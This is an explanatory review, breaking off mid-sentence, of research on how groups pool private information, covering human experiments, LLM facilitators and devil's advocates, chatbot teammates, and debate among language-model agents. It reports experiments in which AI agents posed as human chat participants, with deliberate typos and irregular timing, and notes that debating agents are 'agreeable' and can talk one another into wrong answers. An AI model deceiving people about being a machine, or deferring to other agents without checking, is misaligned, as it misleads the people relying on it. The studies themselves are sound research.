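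All these explanations assume that members want the group to choose well. Toma and Vasiljevic (2012) question that assumption in a literature review, *Motivated information processing in group decision making*. Members of a hiring panel, for example, may each want their own candidate to win, and so have a reason to keep quiet about that candidate's faults. Claudia Toma and Fabrizio Butera compared competing and cooperating groups in 2009 and found that competing members withheld more of their private facts. Faulmüller and colleagues note that competing members were also more reluctant to give up their first preferences. Encouraging everyone to share does not remove the reason competing members have for withholding facts.

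### Sixty-five studies together

In a 2012 meta-analysis, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies of hidden profiles from the previous 25 years. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites their finding that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups in which everyone had all the facts. In the original student-president experiment, they were about four and a half times less likely.

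The meta-analysis also compared two measures of how well a group pools its information, and *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) summarises the results. Coverage, the extent to which a group brings out its private facts, correlated at 0.56 with decision quality. Focus, the extent to which the discussion concentrates on private rather than shared facts, correlated at only 0.25. A group can therefore spend most of a meeting on shared facts and still decide well, provided that the private facts come out at some point.

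Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had found much the same in a single experiment in which groups of three decided which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about shared facts, but only the amount of private information they discussed affected decision quality. A correlation between coverage and good decisions does not prove that one causes the other, since more careful groups may both share more facts and reason better about them.

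### What helped

One remedy changes only what members believe about the task. Stasser and Stewart (1992), in *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, had students read a murder mystery and divided the critical clues among each group's members. Of the groups that believed they had enough evidence to determine who was guilty, 67% named the right suspect, compared with 35% of the groups that believed the evidence was insufficient and that they had to make a judgement. The groups that expected a definite answer also talked more about the critical clues, perhaps because people who expect a proof have a reason to keep looking after they agree. This remedy is harder to apply to a hiring decision, which may have no provable answer.

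Delaying any mention of preferences also helped. In experiments by Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt (2010), which Nicholson and colleagues describe, 61% of people who did not learn their supposed colleagues' preferences solved the hidden profile, compared with 28% of those who did. Knowing the others' preferences hurt performance even when one of them favoured the right option. Among groups that met face to face, 40% of those that exchanged facts before preferences succeeded, compared with 7% of those that began with preferences. Most groups that delayed still failed, and the delay could not remove preferences members had already formed on their own.

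Andrea Hollingshead found in 1996 that groups exchanged information better and made better decisions when they ranked all the options instead of choosing one. A group that only has to choose one can stop once a favourite emerges. Ranking requires it to also compare the options that look weak, which in a hidden profile include the best one.

In 1995, Garold Stasser, Dennis Stewart and Gwen Wittenbaum improved both the exchange of information and the group's decision by making it clearer which members knew what. If everyone knows that one person has studied the candidates' research records, the others know whom to ask, and they have some reason to believe an answer that nobody else can confirm. Changing the size of the group, changing the amount of shared information, and making the group answerable to an outside audience improved neither the exchange nor the decision.

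Felix Brodbeck and colleagues found in 2002 that groups also exchanged more information and decided better when a minority of members genuinely preferred a different option. A dissenter has a motive to mention facts that the majority lacks. In the 1985 study, groups split between B and C did no better than the others, but their factions were arguing over the two worse candidates, and neither had much reason to bring up A's merits.

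Assigned dissent is less reliable, although developers of AI teams have since tried it by instructing agents to disagree. In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues told each member of a three-person group to argue for one candidate and against the other two. These groups discussed more shared and more private facts than groups without such roles, but, as Nicholson and colleagues note, their decisions were no better. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013) did find better decisions when groups used a devil's advocate, whose job is to attack the favoured option. Those groups also reported more personal friction, which could make a good decision harder to carry out. Similar experiments suggest that the benefit may shrink when the hidden profile is stronger.

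### When the facts are out and the group still chooses wrongly

Daniel Gigone and Reid Hastie reported in 1993 that, like the groups with assigned advocates, other groups that had brought out enough information to solve a hidden profile still failed to use the private facts in their decisions. The experiments on early preferences suggest that this may happen because members who already favour an option discount the facts against it. The experiments on memory suggest another reason, which is that a member may state a private fact wrongly and nobody else can tell.

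These problems need different remedies. A group can counter early preferences by committing to a specific check before it decides. In a 2015 experiment by Lukas Thürmer, Frank Wieber and Peter Gollwitzer, some groups made an "if-then" plan: just before the final choice, they would review the advantages of the options they did not favour. These groups did better than groups that had only resolved to review those advantages.

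Lightle and colleagues recommend having more than one person learn each part of the problem, to guard against mistaken memories. Under the sampling formula with p = 0.3, giving a private fact to a second member would raise its chance of coming up from 30% to 51%, and the two holders could correct each other. However, two people would then spend time learning what one could have learned alone. Lightle and colleagues also cite Gwen Wittenbaum and Ernest Park's suggestion that groups train their leaders to ask for private information and keep attention on it, because a leader has the standing to pursue a point that others would drop. Researchers have since given parts of that job to AI facilitators.

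## AI as facilitator of human discussions, from 2022

A facilitator is a person or AI that steers a discussion without supplying the answer. Like a leader, a facilitator who wants to draw out private information has to know or guess who holds it. An AI facilitator can at least read every message in a chat and keep track of who has said what. Westby and Riedl (2022), in *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams*, also tried to infer from the messages what each member believed, so that a system could notice when one person knew something that another didn't.

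### Inferring what teammates know

The data came from 145 people in 29 teams of five. Each team had five minutes to solve a fictional art theft by text chat. One question was which of five suspects was guilty. There were six clues to the answer, one given to every member and the other five each given to a different member. Some members could exchange messages with all four teammates, and others with only one.

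Westby and Riedl then built a software agent to track each person in the recorded chats. The agent had the person's clues and the messages the person sent and received. It kept one set of probabilities for the person's beliefs about the five suspects and another set for each teammate. The person's set started from the clues, while the teammates' sets started at 20% for every suspect because the agent didn't have their clues. The researchers coded each message by hand as a firm or tentative yes or no about a suspect, and gave each code a weight, w.

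A surprising message changes the probabilities more than an expected one. If a suspect's probability is p before the message, the new probability is proportional to p × w^(−log p), where w is the message's weight. Suppose a teammate writes "it might be number 4", which has a weight of 1.4. With natural logarithms, a 20% estimate of that teammate's belief in number 4 rises to 30%, while a 60% estimate rises only to 64%.

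The agent reaches an answer by multiplying the person's own probabilities by each teammate's probabilities raised to a power α between 0 and 1. It ignores the teammates when α is 0 and counts each of them as heavily as the person when α is 1.

The people named the right suspect 66.2% of the time. Using the same messages, the agents reached 77.2% with the most accurate settings. With other settings, they matched the people's actual answers up to 79.7% of the time. Westby and Riedl chose these settings on the same 29 teams, so the agents might do worse on new teams. The agents had their largest advantage when shadowing people with four chat partners, who had access to the most clues but did worse than people with fewer partners. People also gave too little weight to messages that ruled a suspect out, especially tentative ones.

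Westby and Riedl used the model to predict team performance in two ways. First, they estimated each person's α from that person's messages and final answer. The team average explained 51% of the variation in performance, but this is not a forecast, because the estimate uses the same answers that make up the performance score. The second measure uses only messages and estimates how much new information each one should have given its recipient. After a quarter of a team's messages, it explained about 8% of the variation in final performance, compared with at most 3% for a standard test of social perceptiveness in which people judge emotions from photographs of eyes. The improvement is small, and a facilitator that relied on this measure would often misjudge which teams needed help.

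The researchers also simulated an intervention in which each agent sent each teammate the message that would bring the teammate's estimated beliefs closest to those of the person the agent shadowed. The agents' accuracy rose from 77.2% to 82.1%, compared with 79.0% for messages chosen at random. No person saw these messages. The agents could also only forward what someone had already written, so the simulation tested the value of relaying facts around a network, but not of getting a silent member to speak.

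### More facts, same decisions

Large language models made it practical to put an AI facilitator into a live chat. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) gave 281 groups of five people ten minutes to choose one of three invented cities to host a sporting event. If each favourable fact counts as plus one and each unfavourable fact as minus one, the best city scored six overall and the runner-up two. But each member was given only some of the facts, and on those facts alone the runner-up scored three and the best city one or two.

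Some groups had no help, and others saw a single message at the start that told them to encourage everyone to share. A third set had an untrained sixth participant as a human facilitator. In the rest, the facilitator was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which posted a message every 90 seconds and replied whenever someone addressed it. The human and AI facilitators knew nothing about the cities. Both had instructions to make sure everyone was heard and to keep a tally of pros and cons.

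Groups with the AI facilitator mentioned 2.9 more distinct facts than groups without help, and about 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator, without sending more messages. Their most forthcoming members contributed no more than those in other groups, so the gain seems to have come from people who would otherwise have contributed nothing. One likely reason is that the AI addressed a member by name in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators.

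| Facilitation | Every member added a fact | Facts mentioned favoured the best city | Group chose the best city |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 60% | 31% |
| One message | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| Human | 47% | 47% | 30% |
| AI | 61% | 63% | 23% |

The differences in the last column are small enough to be chance (p = 0.42). The extra facts did not help because they rarely changed which city came out ahead when all the facts mentioned were added up, and because most groups whose facts did favour the best city chose another one. The facts favoured the best city in 63% of groups with the AI and 60% of groups without help. Across all conditions, a group's choice depended more on what members had said about the runner-up, their initial favourite, than on what they had said about the best city. Early preferences would produce this pattern, but the experiment can't establish that they were the cause.

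Participants rated the AI better than the human facilitators at drawing out and summarizing information, but also more distracting. Its messages averaged 79 words, compared with nine for the humans, and some people disliked being singled out in front of the group.

### Artificial dissent

If members discount facts that weigh against the option they prefer, a facilitator might help more by arguing against that option directly. People assigned to play devil's advocate often argue without conviction. They may also make themselves unpopular, but a language model has no standing in the group to lose.

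*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested a devil's advocate running on GPT-3.5 with 350 people in 120 groups of two or three, who predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Every member saw the same profile of the defendant and the same prediction from a separate AI system, which the researchers had deliberately trained on biased data. The experiment therefore tested whether groups could resist flawed advice, not whether they could pool private facts. The devil's advocate argued against either the group's majority or the AI system's prediction, and either posted three objections at the start or replied to members throughout.

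Only the version of the advocate that kept arguing against the AI system made groups significantly more accurate, by 0.135 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.269). This is weak evidence, because it was one of four versions and the interval almost includes zero. The versions that opposed the majority had no clear effect. Members of the most accurate groups gave their performance and teamwork the lowest ratings, so people may not choose to keep an advocate that helps them.

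Members with little power may also keep quiet because speaking up is risky. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) formed 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior", and told the junior that the seniors would decide on a bonus. The instructions led seniors to prefer a safe option and juniors a bold one. In half the groups, GPT-4o posted a counterargument every eight messages during one of the two tasks. Juniors were more satisfied with the outcome than in discussions without AI. In an earlier test of such an AI advocate, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), juniors reported feeling less isolated, but one doubted that it was worth the effort if the decision came out the same.

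In the other half of the groups, the junior could also write to the AI privately, and it would reword the point and post it as its own. Juniors' sense that they could speak freely fell by 1.4 points on a seven-point scale, even though the private channel should have made it safer to disagree. They saw their arguments go unanswered, and one senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Across all conditions, the final decision matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. Only 12 juniors had the private channel, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the design has a clear weakness, because hiding the source to protect the junior also hides from the seniors that a colleague holds the view.

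### A facilitator that decides when to speak

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, tested an LLM facilitator that gave summaries, prompted quiet members and played devil's advocate, and reported better decisions. 138 groups of three strangers each chose among three candidates for a professorship. Each candidate had ten attributes, such as teaching and citations, rated average, good or exceptional. The instructions defined the right candidate as the one with the most exceptional ratings. Candidate A had four, and B and C had three each. All members saw the same four attributes, and each saw two more that the others did not. One member's facts favoured A, another's B and the third's C.

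The facilitator ran on GPT-5. Whenever someone posted a message, the model scored three interventions (a summary, a nudge and a devil's advocate message) from 0 to 100 for how much they would help at that moment. A summary scored higher when people were discussing several attributes at once or repeating themselves. A nudge scored higher when someone had gone quiet or had not named any specific attribute. A devil's advocate message scored higher when the group was agreeing quickly without objections. Each intervention scored lower if the facilitator had recently used it. If the highest score was above 70, the model wrote a message of that type, of at most 75 words. If someone posted in the meantime, the system discarded the message and started again with the updated chat.

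In one condition, the whole group saw these messages. In another, each member had a separate facilitator whose messages nobody else saw. A third set of groups had no facilitator.

The facilitator did not know the candidates' ratings or which candidate was right. In the public version, its instructions listed which attributes each member had read about, so it could tell that only one person had read about teaching, but not which candidates taught well. In the private version, they listed only its own member's attributes. A facilitator in a real meeting might have to infer such a list, as Westby and Riedl's agents tried to do. The summaries also counted the exceptional ratings the group had mentioned for each candidate, which was useful because the right answer depended on the number of exceptional ratings.

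Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) voted unanimously for A, compared with 26 of 46 (56.5%) with a facilitator, both when the messages were public and when they were private. The difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.022 for each version), although the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is wide, from 1.15 to 6.28. The researchers excluded 48 other groups, mostly because someone did not cast a final vote.

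Members without a facilitator disclosed an average of 1.7 of the six private facts about A. The average was 2.3 when the facilitator sent public messages, a significant increase on a one-tailed test (p = 0.014). It was 1.9 when the facilitator sent private messages, which was not a significant increase (p = 0.188). The two facilitated conditions did not differ significantly from each other, so it isn't certain that public messages draw out more private facts than private messages do. Groups with private messages repeated public facts about half as often as groups without a facilitator, after allowing for how much they discussed.

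Participants preferred the public facilitator on seven of eight survey questions. Some who received private messages disliked that each member was told something different.

### Where the extra correct decisions came from

Córdova and colleagues also counted how many members of each group had grounds to choose A by the end, meaning that A had the most exceptional ratings among the facts each member had read or heard. The table below combines their figures for groups with fewer than three such members.

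| Members with grounds to choose A | No facilitator | Private messages | Public messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 9 of 15 correct | 10 of 12 correct | 13 of 19 correct |
| Fewer than three | 6 of 31 correct (19%) | 16 of 34 correct (47%) | 13 of 27 correct (48%) |

Most of the improvement came from groups that had not pooled enough facts to convince every member. If the groups with public messages had chosen A as often as equally informed groups without a facilitator, about 17 of them would have chosen it, but 26 did. Better disclosure therefore seems to account for only a small part of the gain with public messages. It seems to account for none of the gain with private messages, because fewer of those groups had three fully informed members than groups without a facilitator. The numbers are small, and the comparison is not randomized.

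Córdova and colleagues suggest that private messages helped members use what they heard, perhaps by repeating facts that went against a member's first preference. The running count of exceptional ratings could have had a similar effect in both conditions. Alternatively, the facilitator may have made groups more willing to agree. One member had reason to choose A before anyone spoke, and the other two could have accepted A without learning why it was better.

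Good evidence shows that facilitated groups agreed more. They sent nearly 60% more messages endorsing a choice, and their odds of voting unanimously for any candidate were more than four times as high. A group in which two members chose A and one chose B counted as wrong, so persuading the last member would raise the score without changing the majority's choice. If 44% of groups without a facilitator had voted unanimously, odds 4.1 times as high would raise that to about 76%. Correct unanimous votes would then rise from 32.6% to about 57%, even if unanimous groups were right no more often than before. Comparing majority votes, or the share of members who chose A, would help show how much of the gain came from greater agreement alone. Agreement has some value to a committee that must be unanimous, but it can also be premature consensus.

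It is also unclear which intervention mattered. Nearly every participant saw a summary, so there is no comparison group without one. Nudges reached 59% of participants in the public condition but 22% in the private one, and accuracy was the same, which suggests that nudges were not essential. Devil's advocate messages reached 76% and 56%, respectively. Because the facilitator chose interventions in response to the conversation, groups that received a particular type already differed from those that did not. No group received summaries at fixed times, which would have shown whether the scoring system helped.

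Alsobay and colleagues' facilitator posted at fixed times and did not improve decisions, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to attribute the difference in results to timing. In the city task, all five members started out preferring the same wrong option and had to judge for themselves how much each fact mattered. In the hiring task, the members disagreed from the start, one of them was already right, and anyone with the facts could find the answer by counting. Starting with such disagreement and having an answer that can be worked out from the facts have both helped human groups without any AI.

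Córdova and colleagues' experiment had no human facilitators, so it cannot show whether a person would have done as well as the AI. In the city task, neither the untrained human facilitators nor the AI improved decisions. Trained facilitators, who typically charge $1,500 to $3,000 a day in the United States, were not part of either experiment.

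## AI agents as members of human teams, from 2023

The AI facilitators that Alsobay, Córdova and their colleagues tested had no information about how good each city or candidate was. An AI that joins a team as a member has its own information, so the team can miss facts in two more ways. People may not ask for a fact that only the AI has, or may not believe it. They may also withhold facts the AI lacks because its answer already seems complete.

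### A ventilator in the intensive-care team

Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI teaming*, observed 180 intensive-care doctors and nurses in 45 teams of four at a Swiss teaching hospital. The teams treated a mannequin that simulated a patient with a heart attack, a collapsed lung or septic shock. The AI agent was an adaptive ventilator, not a language model. It tracked measurements such as oxygen and carbon dioxide levels and automatically adjusted the patient's breathing support. All participants had used it for at least six months.

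A coder noted each time someone in the recordings consulted the ventilator, asked a colleague for information, offered an idea about the diagnosis or voiced a doubt. The researchers counted how often one of these acts directly followed another and compared each count with the number expected by chance. In the table, a score above 1.96 means the sequence occurred significantly more often than expected, and a score below −1.96 means significantly less often. Higher-performing teams scored above the median on a checklist of correct diagnosis and treatment.

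| Sequence | Higher-performing teams | Lower-performing teams |
|---|---|---|
| Consulted the AI, then offered a hypothesis | 3.01 | 1.55 |
| Consulted the AI, then voiced a doubt | 5.09 | 0.87 |
| Asked a colleague, then offered a hypothesis | −2.68 | −3.03 |
| Asked a colleague, then voiced a doubt | −2.06 | −1.92 |

After consulting the ventilator, the better teams were more likely than the others to raise a new idea or an objection, though they did not consult it more often. Bienefeld and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to voice a doubt when it rests on information from a machine, because the objection is less personal.

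The study was observational, so it can't establish that consulting the AI caused any of this. Skilled teams may be better both at reading a ventilator and at treating patients. A doctor may also check the ventilator because they already suspect a collapsed lung, and then speak up. The negative scores for colleagues don't show that colleagues silenced anyone, because the method counts only the very next act, and someone who asks whether the patient's pulse was already slow will often ask something else next. For hypotheses, the gap between better and worse teams is small enough to be due to chance, though it is wider for doubts.

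Anyone on the team could see the ventilator's readings by opening its screens, and a team could reach the right diagnosis without them, so they were not private facts in the strict sense.

### A chatbot on the hiring committee

In a hidden-profile experiment, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) gave an AI team member facts that nobody else had. For *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, they asked 215 students in 81 teams to choose one of four candidates for a job as an airline pilot. There were 40 facts, ten about each candidate, and the best candidate had the most positive facts. The researchers divided the facts into three sets, each containing the same 16 shared facts and eight private ones. Each set on its own favoured the three wrong candidates, although some participants preferred the best one anyway.

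| Candidate | All 40 facts | Any one set of 24 facts |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 7 positive, 3 negative | 3 positive, 3 negative |
| Alpha, Beta and Delta (each) | 4 positive, 6 negative | 4 positive, 2 negative |

In 25 teams, three people each memorised one set and had no AI. Another 28 teams had three people with the same three sets, plus a chatbot called Alex, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and had all 40 facts. In the remaining 28 teams, which had only two people, Alex replaced the third person and had only the third set. Team members talked face to face, and those with Alex typed questions to it on a laptop. They knew Alex had relevant information, but not which facts or how many.

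| | Three people | Three people, Alex with all facts | Two people, Alex with one set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that chose Gamma | 7 of 25 (28%) | 19 of 28 (68%) | 8 of 28 (29%) |
| Shared facts mentioned | 58% | 82% | 86% |
| Private facts mentioned | 39% | 79% | 58% |

The fully informed Alex helped a great deal, but this is weak evidence about pooling information, because the researchers had already pooled it by giving Alex everything the three people knew. Alex also recommended Gamma, so some teams may have just followed its recommendation. But reading its facts does seem to have mattered, since 18 of the 22 teams that got the full list from Alex chose Gamma, compared with one of the six that didn't get it. Teams that asked for the list may, however, have been more careful anyway.

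The partly informed Alex is the real test of how teams handle a private fact. Teams with this version did no better than guessing, but they did no worse than the all-human teams, which had the same facts in total. Replacing a student with a chatbot that had the same information left accuracy unchanged, although with so few teams the true difference could be more than 20 percentage points in either direction.

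### Heard but not used

Teams with the partly informed Alex mentioned about 14 of the 24 private facts, while all-human teams mentioned nine. The teams with Alex also mentioned more shared facts, so the ratio of private to shared facts stayed the same. As with Alsobay and colleagues' facilitator, the extra facts did not lead to better decisions.

The teams discussed Alex's private facts more than those of either human member, although the difference was clearly significant for only one of the two. They therefore seem to have failed to use those facts well. A participant who added Alex's eight private facts to their own 24 would have counted five positive facts and three negative ones for Gamma, and four of each for every other candidate. That was enough to identify Gamma as the best choice without hearing from the other person. Yet only five of the 22 teams that received Alex's full list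 chose Gamma. Eight teams chose Gamma overall, and in each of them at least one person had preferred Gamma before the discussion.

One possible reason is that the participants had to remember their own facts but could see Alex's on the screen. By itself, Alex's list favoured the wrong candidates, and someone who had forgotten a few of Gamma's strengths could easily have followed it.

Zercher and colleagues offer another explanation, arguing that an AI member adds three imbalances to those of an ordinary team. The first, "AI collaboration focus", is how the team deals with the AI. Teams with the partly informed Alex asked for its advice and questioned its answers more than twice as often as teams with the fully informed one. The second, "AI information processing", is whether the team uses the AI's facts to make a better decision, which these teams did not. The third is trust, which was slightly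 lower for the partly informed Alex (3.2 compared with 3.5 on a five-point scale). The researchers attribute this to confirmation, since someone on the team could confirm each fact from the fully informed Alex, but nobody could confirm the private facts from the partly informed one. On the recordings, people seemed more surprised by these private facts than by private facts from each other.

This is uncertain because the researchers set up the partly informed Alex to recommend a wrong candidate. The 13 of 22 teams that rejected the recommendation were right to do so, but they may have discarded Alex's facts along with it. The experiment cannot separate the effect of unconfirmed facts from the effect of bad advice. Faulmüller and colleagues also found that confirmation had no visible effect on whether people changed their minds about a candidate. A general dislike of machines is also an unlikely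 cause, because teams readily followed the same chatbot when it had all the facts.

### Knowing who knows what

Team members can ask for a private fact only if they have some idea who might have it. The psychologist Daniel Wegner and his colleagues introduced the term "transactive memory" in 1985 for a team's knowledge of who knows what. A nurse doesn't need to remember every drug interaction if she knows that the pharmacist does. Transactive memory works when members recognise one another's specialities, trust that expertise, and direct questions and tasks to the right person. This probably explains why groups in the 1995 experiment by Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum pooled information better when they knew which member was the expert on what.

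Meske, Hermanns and Brachten (2026), in *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little*, examined whether this works when one party is a generative model. They interviewed 14 people who regularly used such models at work, and found that the users had a fair idea of what the model was good for, but the model had no lasting record of what they knew. It could pick up their background within a conversation but lost it when they began a new one, which one user compared to a restart. A human colleague who knows that someone has a missing fact can ask for it, but according to the interviewees, the model only reacted to what they typed.

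Users also had a less useful understanding of the model than of a colleague. People learn the limits of a colleague's expertise, but one user complained that the AI "always acts as if it knows everything". Users coped by checking its output. They trusted it to improve text whose content they already knew, but doubted it when it supplied new facts. This habit is sensible with a system that invents things, but it puts a private fact at a disadvantage because that fact is new to everyone else.

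The interviews covered individuals working with a chatbot, not teams, and they record what users believed about the chatbot. Some of the weaknesses also depend on the product. A model that saves notes between conversations loses less information, and designers of shared workspaces have tried to add a memory for the whole group.

The same idea may help explain why the two experiments had such different results. The intensive-care staff had worked with their ventilator for nearly three years on average, and it specialised in one narrow task. The students in Zercher's experiment met Alex shortly before they had to decide, and nobody told them what information it had. If that difference matters, telling a team exactly which documents an AI member has read could be an easy improvement, though Zercher's experiment did not test this.

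Developers could use the AI as the team's record of who knows what. In *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, a review of research on mixed groups, Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) expect this to help large or scattered teams, but warn that members of small teams may learn less about one another as a result.

### Teammates nobody identified as AI

Zercher's participants knew that Alex was a chatbot, and most saw it more as a tool than as a team member. Hiding the source is one way to test whether people discount facts because they come from a machine. Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) hid it for another purpose in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*. They put 905 people into 572 three-person groups for ten minutes of text chat. Some groups were entirely human, and in others AI agents took one or two of the places without the people knowing. The groups ranked items for surviving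 a winter plane crash, debated what a self-driving car should do in a fatal dilemma, or invented a film plot.

A supportive agent encouraged the others and looked for agreement, while a contrarian agent questioned what they said and offered objections. To appear human, the agents wrote casually, made occasional mistakes and posted at irregular intervals. Participants could hardly tell AI teammates from human ones. They labelled 31% of the AI teammates as AI, and 28% of the human teammates.

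The agents still changed the discussion. In groups of two people and one contrarian agent, psychological safety (the sense that one can speak up without being punished) was 0.67 standard deviations lower than in all-human groups. Independent raters also scored discussion quality 0.86 standard deviations lower. One supportive agent raised discussion quality by 0.59 standard deviations and left psychological safety about the same. The raters scored whole transcripts, so some of the difference in quality may come from the agents' own messages.

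Performance followed a different pattern. Everyone did the task alone before and after the chat, and in most conditions AI teammates made no difference to how much people improved. In the survival task, however, people improved 0.88 standard deviations more after a discussion with one contrarian agent than after an all-human discussion. Accuracy and members' ratings had also diverged in Chiang and colleagues' study of a devil's advocate. A team that judges an AI member by how pleasant the discussion was may therefore remove a useful member.

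The experiment did not use a hidden profile, so it can't show whether the agents affected the sharing of private facts. The contrarian agents could plausibly reduce it, because people who feel less safe speaking up tend to say less. But an objection can also give someone a reason to mention a fact they had thought unimportant.

### Better individuals, weaker groups

People can also follow an AI too readily. Fügener and colleagues reported in 2021 that AI advice made people more accurate but reduced their unique knowledge, meaning what they could contribute that the AI could not. Meske and colleagues summarise the study as showing that small groups benefited from the advice, while larger groups could do worse.

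A simple calculation shows how both can happen. Suppose that each person is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, and an AI adviser is right 80% of the time. Someone working alone does better by following the adviser. If everyone in a group follows it, the group is also right 80% of the time, whatever its size. This is slightly better than a majority vote of three people (78%), but worse than a vote of five (84%) or seven (87%).

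Even partial deference to the adviser can make a group less accurate. If each of seven people follows the adviser half the time and their own judgement otherwise, each becomes right 75% of the time instead of 70%, but their majority falls from 87% to 83%. The adviser's mistakes reach several members at once, so the other members are less likely to outvote them. The loss is hard to notice because each person's own accuracy has improved. The same thing happens in the cascade model when a slightly better-informed person chooses first.

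In this calculation, people lose their independent judgements. They keep the facts they memorised beforehand, so a person who adopts the AI's answer may still mention a private fact that contradicts it. Fügener and colleagues' result gives only indirect reason for concern that people won't do so. Hemmatian and colleagues argue more generally that people and AI do better together only if their errors differ and people trust the AI neither too much nor too little.

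### Two opposite risks

| | People don't use the AI's private fact | People defer and stop contributing their own |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for it | Five of 22 teams that received the partly informed chatbot's full list chose the best candidate (Zercher and colleagues) | AI advice raised individual accuracy but reduced unique human knowledge (Fügener and colleagues) |
| Evidence against it | In the best intensive-care teams, consulting the AI often preceded new ideas and doubts (Bienefeld and colleagues) | Teams with a fully informed chatbot mentioned twice as many private facts as teams without one (Zercher and colleagues) |
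| Main weakness of the evidence | The chatbot also recommended a wrong candidate | The loss concerns judgements, not private facts |

Telling people to trust an AI member more would make them more likely to use its private facts, but also more likely to defer to it. Warning them about its mistakes would make both less likely. Asking people to write down their facts, but not their preferences, before they consult the AI might reduce deference without increasing distrust.

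Very few experiments give the AI information that no person on the team has. Hemmatian and colleagues note that most network research covers groups of only people or only AI. Bienefeld and colleagues point out that much of the earlier work on mixed teams used humans who pretended to be the AI. In the studies described here, only the 28 pairs of students who worked with the partly informed Alex had an AI teammate with private facts, and it ran on a model from 2023. A better test would vary the chatbot's facts and its recommendation separately. If teams still failed when Alex listed its private facts and recommended nobody, bad advice could not be the reason.

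## Discussion and conformity among language-model agents, from 2023

Language-model agents working in a team without people can still persuade one another of a wrong answer. The first experiments on such teams tested whether several copies of a model answer a question better after discussing it, and gave every copy the same facts.

### Multi-agent debate

Most later work builds on a procedure that Du, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Several agents, usually copies of one model, answer a question separately. Each then reads the others' answers and reasoning and writes an updated answer. The agents repeat this for a set number of rounds, and by the end they usually agree. Later versions settle any remaining disagreement by majority vote.

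In one example, a treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent makes a mistake in its algebra and answers that there are 225 gems in total, while the other correctly answers 595. After reading the other's working, the first agent corrects the number of rubies but makes a new mistake with the emeralds and answers 560. In the next round it accepts 595.

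Du and colleagues hoped that agents would catch one another's mistakes this way, but it is hard to establish that they do. In the last round of the example, the first agent writes only that it agrees with the second, so it may have checked the sum or deferred without checking.

The main experiments used three copies of ChatGPT and two rounds of debate.

| | Arithmetic | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
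| One agent | 67% | 77% |
| One agent that reviews its own answer | 72% | 75% |
| Three agents, majority vote only | 69% | 81% |
| Three agents, debate | 82% | 85% |

Debate clearly beat voting on arithmetic but not on school mathematics, given standard errors of two to five points. Debate also beat a single agent on factual questions, though Du and colleagues did not report a majority vote for those. In some cases every agent started with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one, which a vote on the first answers could not have produced.

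Du and colleagues also noticed that the agents were rather "agreeable", perhaps because of how developers train models to follow instructions. Prompts that made the agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers.

### Debate against voting

A debate combines several answers and also lets the agents influence one another. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, measured how much each part contributes by comparing majority votes taken before and after discussion. They ran teams of five identical agents on seven benchmarks, using two small models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama3.1-8B. The table gives average accuracy when every agent sees all the others' answers.

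| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Voting alone produced all of the improvement over a single agent, and debate then reduced that improvement. For Qwen, however, the gap between voting and two rounds of debate comes entirely from arithmetic, where the vote was right 99% of the time before the debate and 76% after it. On the other six benchmarks combined, the two methods performed equally well. The result is better evidence that debate adds little to voting than that it does harm.

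The arithmetic result is also the reverse of what Du and colleagues found. The two experiments used different models and different numbers of agents, and neither experiment shows why the results differ. Voting works best when agents make different mistakes, because the wrong votes are then spread over several answers. The copies of ChatGPT gained only two points from voting, so they may have made the same mistakes more often than the copies of Qwen did.

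Choi and colleagues prove that a large vote is nearly always right as long as the right answer is the single most likely one. Suppose there are K possible answers, and the right one is more likely than its nearest rival by a margin Δ. With N independent agents, where N is greater than K/Δ², the vote is right with probability of at least

1 − exp(−N(Δ/√K − 1/√N)²).

If each agent gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time, the formula applies only to teams of more than 100 agents. A separate result covers smaller teams.

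### Why debate might leave accuracy unchanged

A second theorem, about the discussion itself, uses a model in which an agent's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer. The agent gives each answer with probability equal to that answer's share of the total count. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's count for every agent that gave that answer.

Suppose that five agents each start with a count of six for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. On average, three of the five answer correctly. Each agent then adds all five answers, including its own, to its counts, and its belief in the right answer averages (6 + 3)/(10 + 5), which is still 60%. The belief rises to 73% if all five are right and falls to 47% if only one is. All the possible outcomes balance out, so the expected belief never changes. Mathematicians call a process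 with this property a martingale.

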